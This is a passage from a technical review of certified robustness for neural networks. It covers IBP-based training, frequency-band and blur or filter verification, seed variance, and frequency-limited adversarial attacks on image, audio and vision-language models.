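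For pixel-norm balls, IBP tends to train better networks than tighter methods do, even though it is the crudest kind of bound propagation. Mao and colleagues cite work that attributes this to the tighter methods' losses being discontinuous and highly sensitive to small changes in the weights. The leading methods therefore keep IBP but combine it with adversarial attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_{\text{ver}}$. SABR runs PGD first and then applies IBP only to a small box around the point that the attack found. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, but this does not affect soundness, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

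### Training for a band

Hanspal and colleagues put the encoding network in front of the classifier during training and minimised the same kind of upper bound, but calculated over the coefficients. They report that this raised verified robustness to their specifications "by up to 50%".

It is unclear from the abstract whether the 50% gain is relative or in percentage points. Starting from a verified accuracy of 40%, a relative gain of 50% would give 60%, while a gain of 50 points would give 90%. Since verified accuracy can't exceed 100%, the starting value was at most 67% if the gain is relative and at most 50% if it is in points. Either way, the original network lacked a certificate for at least a third of the pictures on the specification that improved most. The other specifications gained no more than this, and perhaps much less, because the reported figure is "up to" 50%.

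They trained with two kinds of bounds. One is IBP. They label the other FB, probably because it combines auto_LiRPA's forward and backward modes, which express limits as linear functions. FB training took 150 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and IBP training about 500. In most runs the perturbation started from a small size at epoch 11 and reached its full size at epoch 140, along an S-shaped curve. If $s$ is the completed fraction of the schedule, the completed fraction of the increase is

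$$\frac{s^{1.5}}{s^{1.5}+(1-s)^{1.5}},$$

which is 16% a quarter of the way through and 50% at the midpoint. For IBP they stretched the growth over more epochs because it constrains the network more severely.

An FB epoch involves more computation, so epoch counts alone don't show which method is faster. Training for 500 epochs is also not unusual for this kind of work. For example, the sample command for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* lowers the learning rate at epochs 1,400 and 1,700. Later training techniques, some of which Hanspal and colleagues used for their IBP runs, have shortened such schedules.

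Linear bounds are much more practical in training when there are few inputs. For a network with 62,000 neurons and a small colour picture with 3,072 values, the forward mode needs about 380 million slopes, or 1.5 gigabytes for each picture in a training batch. With the 18 inputs of a nine-coefficient band, it needs about 9 megabytes per picture.

IBP gains nothing comparable, and for the DFT it may be worse than training for the ball. At the matched budget, as explained earlier, its separate pixel ranges recreate the whole ball. The ranges can be wider if IBP processes the real and imaginary parts through the two transform layers in sequence. With nine coefficients and a radius of 8/255, some pixels then get ±13/255. The IBP loss for the band therefore can't be lower than the loss for the ball, so training on it should reduce ordinary accuracy at least as much. This would explain why IBP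 needed the gentler schedule. It also suggests that the usual preference for IBP may not carry over to frequency bands.

### What the whole ball costs

According to Hanspal and colleagues, the main advantage of band training is that it should reduce ordinary accuracy less than training against every perturbation in the pixel-norm ball. The loss of ordinary accuracy from training against the whole ball is well documented. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where a CNN7 with standard training reaches 91.27% accuracy. Each method trains a separate network for each radius.

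Some of the figures come from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, who searched automatically for better training settings. Others come from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Their method, AD-CERT, combines an IBP loss with a loss that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". They also list results for CC-DIST, which trains the network to imitate the teacher's internal features, and for SortNet, an architecture without ReLUs whose design limits how fast its output can change as its input changes.

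| Method | Source | Ordinary, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Mao and colleagues | 88.67% | about 0% | 78.71% | about 0% |
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
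| CC-DIST | Melis and colleagues | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, newer methods have raised verified accuracy from 55.99% with plain IBP to 65.08% with AD-CERT. At 8/255, a 2021 version of IBP already reached 34.97%, and the best ReLU network in the table is less than one point above that. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at larger radii has stalled.

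At 2/255, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 9.9. At 8/255, the losses are 12.6 points and a further 24.4. Yet at the larger radius the two networks have nearly the same adversarial accuracy, 35.93% for PGD training and 36.02% for MTL-IBP. Most of the loss therefore comes from making robustness provable, with very little gain in resistance to attack. Melis and colleagues find a similar gap between AD-CERT's networks and their teachers, 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 at 8/255.

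This suggests that skipping certified training may be the way to get a low-band certificate with the least loss. If a verifier can already prove the band specification for enough images on a network with standard or adversarial training, the user avoids the larger part of the loss. Whether this is realistic depends on the band, the budget and the application.

### Does training for a band cost less?

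For any fixed network, the worst loss over a band set cannot exceed the worst loss over a ball that contains it. An ideal training method could therefore achieve a worst-case loss on the band set at least as low as on the ball, with the same ordinary accuracy. For example, training a network to tolerate a brightness shift of a single level should barely reduce its ordinary accuracy.

But training minimises an upper bound, which may not shrink when the perturbation set does. The argument has a good chance of holding with linear bounds, but it fails with IBP and the DFT at the matched budget, for the reason given above. The claim is therefore too strong as a general one, because whether it holds depends on which bounds the training uses.

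Comparing band-trained and ball-trained networks fairly is also difficult. Every certified training method can trade ordinary accuracy for verified accuracy by changing its settings, so comparing one network of each kind can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other. Their retuned version of CROWN-IBP, an older method, reached 76.33% ordinary and 60.94% verified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in the earlier benchmark by Mao and colleagues. Better tuning alone raised ordinary accuracy by almost nine points, so a band-trained network that beats a ball-trained one by five points may only have had better settings.

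Tuning can also inflate results because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their performance on the test pictures. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate validation pictures instead, every front at 2/255 was strictly worse. Published ball results, including those in the table, are therefore probably a little optimistic, and band results would be too if tuned the same way.

A fair test would tune band training and ball training equally and measure both on the same band specification. It should include the ball-trained network because that network's pixel certificates also cover the band. Verified accuracy for the band can't be compared directly with verified accuracy for the ball, since they count proofs of different statements.

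Training for the pixel-norm ball also doesn't guarantee good behaviour under larger smooth changes. Mao and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits against 15 kinds of corruption unseen in training. Certified training helped with several, but both adversarial and certified training failed on changes in brightness. A user whose main worry is lighting could therefore lose a lot of accuracy by training for the ball and still not be protected against lighting changes. A band specification helps here only if its budget is large enough to include realistic lighting changes, and the matched budgets in these experiments are too small.

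### From day towards night

Hanspal and colleagues also used CODaN to test the specification that moves a day picture's wave amplitudes towards those of a night picture as a single number $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. They trained two networks on CODaN's day pictures. For the second network, they altered the training pictures in the frequency domain to look more like night.

They tried ranges of $\alpha$ up to 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and paired day pictures with night pictures that the networks had not seen. The second network had the higher verified accuracy, so exposure to night-like pictures helped even without certified training. But for both networks, the verifier could prove robustness only for small values of $\alpha$.

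Small values of $\alpha$ can still mean visible changes. In the earlier two-pixel example, the brighter pixel falls from 0.9 to 0.2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 darkens it by about nine brightness levels, more than an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 allows. Hanspal and colleagues attribute the result to the large change in intensity between day and night and to the lack of certified training for this specification. They did not attempt such training because of the time needed to rebuild the encoding network repeatedly.

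Splitting the input range could extend the proofs without retraining. Because the specification has only one input, a user could divide its range, 0 to 0.1, into 100 pieces and verify each separately. Bounds over such narrow ranges should be much tighter, and most of the remaining failures would then be real changes of label, which only a better network could fix.

### The luck of the seed

The verified accuracy of one trained network may not reliably predict that of another trained the same way. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the pictures, which are generated from a number called a seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports on ten small networks for handwritten digits that differed only in their seeds and each had an ordinary accuracy of about 99.5%. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.007, the verifier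 $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved an average of 54.3% of the specifications, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points.

The steepness of the curve helps explain such a spread. The average fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. At a radius in between, a network that tolerates only slightly larger changes than another can therefore look far more robust. Band specifications could show the same effect wherever verified accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows.

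The spread was smaller in the study's other task, recognising frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, where the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Picking the best seed wasn't a reliable remedy, because the networks' scores on one half of the 100 test pictures didn't always predict their scores on the other half. The correlation between the two halves was at least 0.97 for the digits, but as low as 0.31 for Mars.

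The study's design may exaggerate the contrast with ordinary accuracy. The researchers stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy, so the accuracies were bound to be nearly equal. Some networks may also have trained longer than others, which could itself affect their robustness. The researchers used no certified training, so the spread may be smaller for networks that have had it.

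Still, chance could account for some published gains. The study lists 11 papers on certified robustness that give no confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them is 9.85 points. Many of the differences in the CIFAR-10 table above are below one point. A gain of 50 percentage points from band training would be hard to attribute to chance if it held over several seeds, but a gain of five points on a single pair of networks would be very weak evidence.

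## How do blurring and audio filters fit into frequency-domain certification?

Hanspal and colleagues certified networks against waves added to a picture. Blurring instead weakens waves the picture already contains, and a microphone that muffles a voice does something similar to sound. Both are filters, which replace each pixel or sound sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Researchers have also written specifications for filters. Most of these have a single input, so they show how much a verifier gains from having few inputs.

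### Filters multiply frequency coefficients

A filter's kernel is the small array that holds its weights. For a kernel $h$, the filtered picture is

$$(h*x)[m,n]=\sum_{a,b}h[a,b]\,x[m-a,n-b].$$

This operation, convolution, adds up shifted copies of the picture. Shifting a wave multiplies its coefficient by a complex number of magnitude 1, so adding weighted copies multiplies the coefficient by a weighted sum of such numbers. This is the convolution theorem:

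$$\widehat{h*x}[k,l]=H[k,l]\,\hat{x}[k,l],\qquad H[k,l]=\sum_{a,b}h[a,b]\,e^{-2\pi i(ka+lb)/N}.$$

The number $H[k,l]$ is the filter's gain at that frequency. A gain of 1 leaves the wave unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative gain swaps its crests and troughs. The theorem is exact if the image wraps around at its edges, but software often pads the border with zeros, which makes the theorem slightly inaccurate there. This doesn't affect certificates, because the verifier works with the filtered pixel values.

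For example, six sound samples might contain a slow tone that completes one cycle and a fast tone that completes two. A simple low-pass filter, which weakens fast waves, replaces each sample with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, counting the first and last samples as neighbours. Its gain for a wave of $k$ cycles is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi k/6)$.

| Signal | Before filtering | Gain | After filtering |
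|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tone | 4, 2, −2, −4, −2, 2 | 0.75 | 3, 1.5, −1.5, −3, −1.5, 1.5 |
| Fast tone | 4, −2, −2, 4, −2, −2 | 0.25 | 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Both together | 8, 0, −4, 0, −4, 0 | – | 4, 1, −2, −2, −2, 1 |

The filter lowers the slow tone's height by 1 and the fast tone's by 3. If the recording were twice as loud, the filter would lower them by 2 and 6. An additive band specification allows the same changes whatever the recording contains, including adding a tone that the recording lacks. For example, if the band includes the three-cycle wave, the specification allows adding (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) even to silence. No filter can add a missing tone, because any gain multiplied by zero is zero.

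The two kinds of specification are still closely related. If every gain can vary separately between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, each coefficient can change by up to $\epsilon\,|\hat{x}[k,l]|$. The allowed pictures therefore lie in a band set with a separate limit for each coefficient, proportional to how much of that wave the picture contains. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a mean brightness of 0.5, the whole picture can brighten or darken by 0.05, or nearly 13 levels out of 255, while a faint wave with a coefficient of 0.0005 can change by only 0.00005.

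A low-band certificate gives little assurance against blur, because most of the change that blur makes to a detailed picture lies outside the band. On a 32-by-32 picture, for example, a blur that averages each three-by-three block has gains of at least 0.97 for the nine lowest frequencies, so it barely changes them, but its gain for the fastest horizontal wave is −1/3.

### One number for the strength of a blur

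Verifiers could handle filters before anyone had a good way to specify them. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* mentions that its verifier could accept convolutions of the original image. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, described haze, contrast and blur each by a single strength $\epsilon$, but they formally verified only haze. Haze blends each pixel with a fog colour $C$, giving $(1-\epsilon)x+\epsilon C$, which is linear in $\epsilon$. In frequency terms, it multiplies every wave except the uniform one by $1-\epsilon$. Their blur, which they only tested, used a Gaussian kernel that widens as $\epsilon$ grows. The kernel's weights depend on $\epsilon$ through an exponential, which their verifier's linear constraints cannot express exactly.

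Brückner and Lomuscio avoid the exponential by blending two fixed kernels. One is the identity, which leaves the picture unchanged, and the other is the full blur or sharpening kernel $P$. A strength $z$ between 0 and 1 moves from one to the other. For a three-pixel camera shake along a diagonal, the blended kernel is

$$K(z)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&\tfrac{z}{3}\\[2pt]0&1-\tfrac{2z}{3}&0\\[2pt]\tfrac{z}{3}&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

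Convolution is linear in the kernel, so the filtered picture is

$$K(z)*x=x+z\,(P*x-x),$$

and each gain becomes $1+z(H-1)$. Ordinary machine-learning software computes $P*x$ once. A linear layer in front of the classifier then takes $z$ as its only input, with $P*x-x$ as its weights and $x$ as its bias. The same method works with several strengths, at the cost of one more convolution for each.

This layer is simpler than the encoding network for a band. A blur kernel's weights are never negative and add up to 1, so blurred pixels stay between 0 and 1 and the layer needs no clipping. The three-by-three sharpening kernel, however, has 2 in the centre and −1/4 at each of the four nearest neighbours, so it triples the contrast of a checkerboard pattern and can give a white pixel on a black background a value of 2. The layer that Brückner and Lomuscio describe doesn't clip such values, so a sharpening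 certificate may not cover the image a camera would store.

The blend also leaves out some changes that a user might expect it to cover, such as shorter camera shakes. Halfway to a nine-pixel shake, the kernel gives 5/9 of the weight to the central pixel and 1/18 to each of the other eight, which produces a sharp picture with a faint smear over it. No value of $z$ produces a real five-pixel shake, which gives 1/5 of the weight to each of five pixels. Each length and direction of shake therefore needs its own verifier run.

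Brückner and Lomuscio used the verifier Venus with input splitting and a time limit of 1,800 seconds per query. Their largest network was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of 50 correctly classified images Venus proved robust for every strength from 0 to 1. Venus found a counterexample for each of the other images.

| Kernel width | Box blur | Sharpening | Shake at 0° | Shake at 45° | Shake at 90° | Shake at 135° |
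|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| 5 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 |
| 7 | 14 | 40 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

The drop for wide blurs reflects real fragility in the network, since the verifier found a counterexample for every failure. The drop is unsurprising, because a nine-pixel box blur removes most of the detail. Along a row of 32 pixels, it reduces every wave of three or more cycles to less than a quarter of its height. When the strength of the same blur is limited to at most 0.2, 46 of the 50 pictures are certified.

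Across all kernels and strengths, Brückner and Lomuscio ran 6,000 queries on ResNet18 and 5,400 on three small networks for handwritten digits, and none timed out. Queries averaged about two seconds for a digit and between 75 and 300 seconds for a ResNet18 image. On the digits, the results depended heavily on the direction of the blur, a weakness that a single pixel-norm radius would not show. With a nine-pixel motion blur at full strength, the verifier proved 36 of 45 specifications at 90 degrees but only 13 at 135 degrees.

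The baseline was an older method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed that covers every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. It gives each pixel a range from the darkest to the brightest value in its neighbourhood and lets all the pixels vary independently. In 788 queries on four sets of networks it proved nothing, and the verifier returned counterexamples to 784. But this isn't a comparison of two ways to prove the same statement. The baseline attempts a much broader claim about blur, and it may fail because that claim is false, because the pixel ranges are too loose, or both. (*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* returns to broad families of kernels and combines them with independent noise.)

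### Filters on speech and heart recordings

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* introduced VeriS, a tool that encodes a filter as the same straight line from $x$ to $P*x$. VeriS applies low-pass, high-pass and echo filters to spoken commands and heart recordings, and motion blur to pictures. If an echo has half the amplitude of the original sound, frequencies at which the two are in phase get a gain of 1.5, and those at which they are exactly out of phase get 0.5.

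VeriS also covers time-warping, which speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others. Time-warping is not a filter because its weights change over time, so the convolution theorem doesn't apply. A tone played faster has a higher pitch, so time-warping can create frequencies that the recording lacked.

The verifier solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78%), meaning it returned either a proof or a counterexample. The time limit was 30 seconds for filters and 60 seconds for time-warping.

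| Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on speech | 1,005 | 46 | 29 |
| Filters on heart recordings | 478 | 258 | 128 |
| Motion blur on pictures | 1,099 | 456 | 65 |
| Time-warping of speech | 380 | 0 | 700 |
| Time-warping of heart recordings | 567 | 0 | 297 |

The verifier proved 3,529 specifications, or 64%, and showed that another 14% were false. The paper's abstract describes all 78% as successfully verified, which overstates how many guarantees users of these networks would get.

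The verifier did best on speech filters, solving 356 of 360 low-pass problems and 354 of 360 high-pass ones. Since it found only 46 counterexamples for speech across all three filters, at least 664 of those 710 answers were proofs. For heart recordings it solved 250 of 288 low-pass problems and 246 of 288 high-pass ones, but many of the answers were counterexamples. With the filter strength limited to 0.1, the three filters together gave 248 proofs and 5 counterexamples on heart recordings. At full strength they gave 77 proofs and 174 counterexamples, so a filter that leaves a word recognisable can evidently remove what a network uses to classify a heartbeat.

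### An attack that changes 64 or 128 gains

A one-number blend allows only a fixed pattern of gains, scaled up or down. Recording equipment and rooms can favour some frequencies and weaken others in many different patterns. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (ICASSP 2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues let an attacker choose each gain separately.

Their two networks, CNN14 and a transformer named PaSST, take a mel spectrogram, a table that shows how strong each frequency band is at each moment. The bands follow human hearing, so they are narrow for low pitches and wide for high ones. The attack multiplies each band by one gain between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ for the whole recording, so it sets 128 gains for PaSST and 64 for CNN14. An ordinary attack could change every entry of the table separately.

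The attack is a version of PGD that starts with every gain at 1, sums the loss gradient over time in each band, and raises or lowers the band's gain according to the sign of the sum. Dettmer and colleagues tested it on environmental sounds, spoken words and musical notes, using five trained copies of each network for each dataset. Even small values of $\epsilon$ sharply lowered accuracy, although the networks had been trained with several kinds of data augmentation, including random changes in volume. The attack did significantly better than a random search in every case except CNN14 on musical notes. The altered recordings sound more natural than ordinary adversarial examples because the attack preserves rhythm and timing.

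Adversarial training with these filters made PaSST much more resistant, even with small values of $\epsilon$. It slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered sounds and took up to ten times as long.

The attack could probably be stronger. At $\epsilon=1$ an attacker can erase the sound by setting every gain to zero, but neither PGD nor the random search found this reliably. The exact derivative with respect to a gain also weights the gradients by the spectrogram's values, whereas the update formula sums them unweighted. The true robust accuracy may therefore be lower than the measured one. Dettmer and colleagues name formal verification against filters as important future work.

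The specification would be easy to write because each entry of the altered spectrogram is a gain times a known number, so one linear layer with 64 or 128 inputs is enough. If the network takes the logarithm of the spectrogram, as many audio networks do, multiplying a band by a gain $g$ becomes adding $\log g$ to it. Proving the specification would be much harder than proving one for a one-number blend. Input splitting is impractical with so many inputs, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on good bounds. The attacks also suggest that many of these specifications are false for networks without adversarial training.

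### How much do few inputs help?

In the VeriS experiments, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN solved 95% of the low-pass problems when it split the range of the single input, but only 39% when it split undecided ReLUs. For high-pass filters, the figures were 95% and 34%. The gap was smaller for motion blur, with between 77% and 81% solved with input splitting and between 65% and 70% without it. The specifications and networks were identical, so the difference must come from how the verifier searched.

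Part of the advantage comes from geometry. As $z$ grows, the picture moves along a straight line in pixel space, and one layer of 1,000 ReLUs can divide a line into at most 1,001 linear pieces, far fewer than the limit for nine inputs. Time-warping also has a single input, but the recording follows a bent path, and the layers that compute the warping bring the combined speech networks to about 48 million neurons. Splitting the input helped much less with time-warping. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN solved 25% to 47% of the problems this way, depending on the warping pattern, compared with 23% to 41% when it split ReLUs.

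*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) examines a network with only 92,481 parameters that detects new wildfires in small infrared images taken from the air. The first test asked whether making a fire brighter could lower the network's score. This specification has one input and follows a straight line, like the filter blends. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN answered all 2,011 queries within five minutes, with 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples.

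They then asked whether the network would still detect a fire that the sensor blurs. A distant fire is almost a single point, and a point contains every frequency in equal amounts, so each frequency coefficient of its blurred image is the blur's gain at that frequency times the fire's intensity. This specification has four inputs: two for the fire's position within a pixel, one for the width of the blur and one for intensity. The verifier had four hours and a graphics processor for each query. It found proofs for 548 queries and counterexamples for 212, and ran out of time on the other 1,251. The average proof took more than two hours.

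Four inputs are still few, so the difficulty must have other causes too. The sensor maker's blur formula is nonlinear, and Refaeli and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that has 256 hidden neurons. The verifier has to bound this network before it can bound the detector. The replacement also weakens the guarantee, because the proofs apply only to the network's approximation of the blur. The approximation error was below the sensor's noise on the samples they checked, but they have not proved this for every setting.

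A band specification falls between these cases. It has no nonlinear formula to imitate, and its images depend linearly on the coefficients before clipping, as in a filter blend. But the DFT bands of nine to 49 coefficients had 18 to 98 inputs, so the success of one-input filter proofs doesn't guarantee success on these bands.

Proofs also add less when there is only one input, because testing can cover a single range of values quite well. Paterson and colleagues searched for the smallest amount of haze that changed a network's label for a traffic sign, once with tests and once with a formal verifier. Both methods gave the same answer on all 30 signs checked with two small networks. With 18 inputs, trying just ten values of each would take $10^{18}$ tests, so only a proof can cover the whole set.

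## What can still fool a network that holds each kind of certificate?

A picture that fools a certified network must lie outside the certified set. A low-band set excludes sharper changes, smooth changes above the budget, and smooth changes mixed with noise. A pixel-norm ball excludes any change that alters even one pixel by more than the radius, including most real fog and shadow. So how much either certificate protects a network depends on which changes networks fail on.

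### Which frequencies attacks use

Many researchers have described adversarial changes as faint high-frequency noise. If that were always true, a low-band certificate would rule out almost nothing that an attacker would try. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) say this belief arose because people assumed that a change they couldn't see had to be high-frequency, and because early defences that blurred or compressed pictures seemed to work. Most of the experiments behind the belief used CIFAR-10.

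To test it, they limited PGD attacks to chosen DCT frequencies, ordered from 0 (lowest) to 63 (highest). They attacked ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. High-frequency attacks did the most damage to the normally trained CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training reversed this, leaving the network most vulnerable to low frequencies. The ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies under both kinds of training. The pattern stayed the same with a different architecture, with resized pictures and with $\ell_2$ attacks, so the dataset is the most likely cause.

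How much networks rely on low frequencies to learn also varies by dataset. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

Two details limit what these results imply for band certificates. The "low" half of the spectrum in this study contains about 50% of all frequencies, while the widest band Hanspal and colleagues tested contains less than 5%. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks also include frequencies outside their band, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge, because each step keeps only the sign of the filtered gradient. The sign of a smooth cosine is a square wave, and about 19% of a square wave's power is in higher frequencies. An attack labelled "low-frequency" may therefore succeed partly because of the higher frequencies it contains.

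In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) let attacks on ImageNet networks use any frequency, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. The attacks had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high end. The study measured something different from the earlier ImageNet study, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one. Shao and colleagues added up the power of all waves with the same number of cycles, whatever their direction, and there are many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones. In a 224-by-224 picture, the waves with 56 to 112 cycles make up three quarters of all waves with up to 112 cycles. White noise would therefore also appear to favour high frequencies on this measure. The networks could be more sensitive to each low-frequency wave even if most of the attack's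 power is at high frequencies.

The lowest range in the analysis, below 3.5 cycles per picture, contains only 37 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel, close in size to the 49-coefficient band in the verification experiments. Since unrestricted attacks put little power there, a certificate for such a band would rule out few of the changes they normally find. But unrestricted attacks find whichever changes fool the network most easily, so only an attack confined to the low band can test whether changes there can fool it too.

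*Same Answer, Different Representations* reports such a test on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. The attacks used 400 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. They succeeded on 81.25% of questions when all frequencies were available, 79% with low frequencies only and 82.25% with high frequencies only. The gap between the two bands is 13 questions out of 400, which is too small to show that either is more dangerous. Each type of attack changed about 95% of the model's answers, but not all of these changes counted as successes.

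The same paper also reports that random noise in any band, at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255, changed about half the answers. That is surprisingly high, since rotating the picture changed only 12% of this model's answers. Something other than the noise may have contributed, such as a difference in how the software prepared the pictures, so the attack results are better evidence.

| Networks | Test | Frequencies that mattered most |
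|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | Attacks limited by frequency, Maiya and colleagues | High |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Attacks limited by frequency, Maiya and colleagues | Low |
| TinyImageNet and ImageNet, both kinds of training | Attacks limited by frequency, Maiya and colleagues | Low and middle |
| ImageNet, without adversarial training | Total power of unrestricted attacks, Shao and colleagues | High |
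| Qwen3-VL-2B | Attacks limited by frequency, *Same Answer, Different Representations* | Low and high about equally |

Adversarial changes are therefore not always mainly high-frequency. A low-band certificate addresses a weakness in many networks, including adversarially trained ones, but it does not rule out other attacks.

A frequency-band certificate may not even rule out some low-frequency attacks, because the attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B could make much larger smooth changes than a matched budget allows. A single wave with an amplitude of 8/255 needs a coefficient of about 0.0157 at its own frequency and one of equal size at the mirror frequency. The matched budget for 49 coefficients is 0.00064, about 25 times smaller. An attacker can therefore leave the certified set with one low-frequency wave that changes no pixel by more than 8/255.

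Two studies suggest that a user should not expect low-band robustness to spread far beyond the band, though neither used certified training. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks for each dataset, each against attacks at one frequency, and then attacked every network at every frequency. The networks did well at the frequency they had trained on. Training at middle or high frequencies also protected them over a fairly broad range, while training at low frequencies protected a narrower one. Shao and colleagues tried to make networks rely more on low frequencies by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. This shifted the networks' reliance a lot but improved their resistance to unrestricted attacks only slightly or not at all.

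### Attacks built from local wave patches

A DFT wave extends across the whole picture, whereas an edge or a patch of texture occupies only part of it. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, built attacks from Gabor frames, which are collections of short waves that each have their own position and frequency. A frame contains more patterns than the picture has pixels, so the patterns overlap. The attack limits the change $\delta$ by

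$$\delta^{\mathsf T}M\delta\le\epsilon^2,$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on the patterns and on how much they overlap. The allowed changes form an ellipsoid, which extends further in some directions than in others.

Each attack altered pictures using one network, and the table shows how often, on average, those pictures fooled other networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of pixel attacks, and Fourier PGD is an earlier frequency attack. The defended networks had adversarial training, sometimes combined with other defences.

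| Attack | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor attack | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

Kouni and colleagues conclude that the structure of the transform matters more than the choice between high and low frequencies. This also matters for band certificates, because a short wave confined to one part of a picture is a mixture of many DFT waves, so a certificate for a narrow band doesn't cover it.

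The comparison probably favours the new attack, though. The two older attacks had to stay within an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 4/255 on ImageNet or 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and Kouni and colleagues gave their ellipsoid the same volume as that ball. With so many pixels, equal volume is a weak constraint on the size of a change. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, a sphere with the volume of the 4/255 ball has an $\ell_2$ radius of about 2.9, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. An ellipsoid of the same volume extends even further in some directions, so some of the attack's success may come from making larger changes where networks are most sensitive. Many of the altered pictures may also lie outside the ball, so these results don't conflict with any pixel-norm certificate at 4/255.

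### Blur and noise together

A network with two certificates can also fail when both kinds of change occur at once. In the earlier four-pixel linear classifier, the correct class leads by 0.4. A matched band of uniform brightness and the first cosine can reduce that lead by at most 0.21, and independent noise of up to 0.03 per pixel can reduce it by at most 0.03 × 9.5, or about 0.29. The classifier therefore passes both specifications, but the two changes together can reduce the lead by 0.50, which changes the label.

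VeriDou, the tool introduced in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, measures how often this happens with blur. Its developers ran three verifiers on 14,340 problems each, with a 30-second limit per problem. The problems involved five networks or groups of networks, for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

They began with Brückner and Lomuscio's blends, in which a single number sets how far the picture moves from unaltered to one fixed blur. They then let the kernel's weights vary separately, and finally added independent noise of up to 0.04, about ten brightness levels, to half or all of the pixels. One linear layer in front of the network takes the kernel weights and noise values as inputs.

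The table adds up the results in the final supplement for motion blur at seven angles, with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN as the verifier. Each row covers 2,100 problems.

| Allowed changes | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend towards one blur | 1,113 | 598 | 389 |
| Separate kernel weights | 912 | 865 | 323 |
| Separate weights, noise on half the pixels | 534 | 1,198 | 368 |
| Separate weights, noise on all pixels | 349 | 1,446 | 305 |

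Adding noise to a specification can't remove a violation, because the noise may be zero, so the true number of violations could not fall from the second row to the fourth. The size of the rise, from 41% of the problems to 69%, is the useful finding. Undecided problems can't fully explain it, because the share in the second row would be only 57% even if every undecided problem there were a violation.

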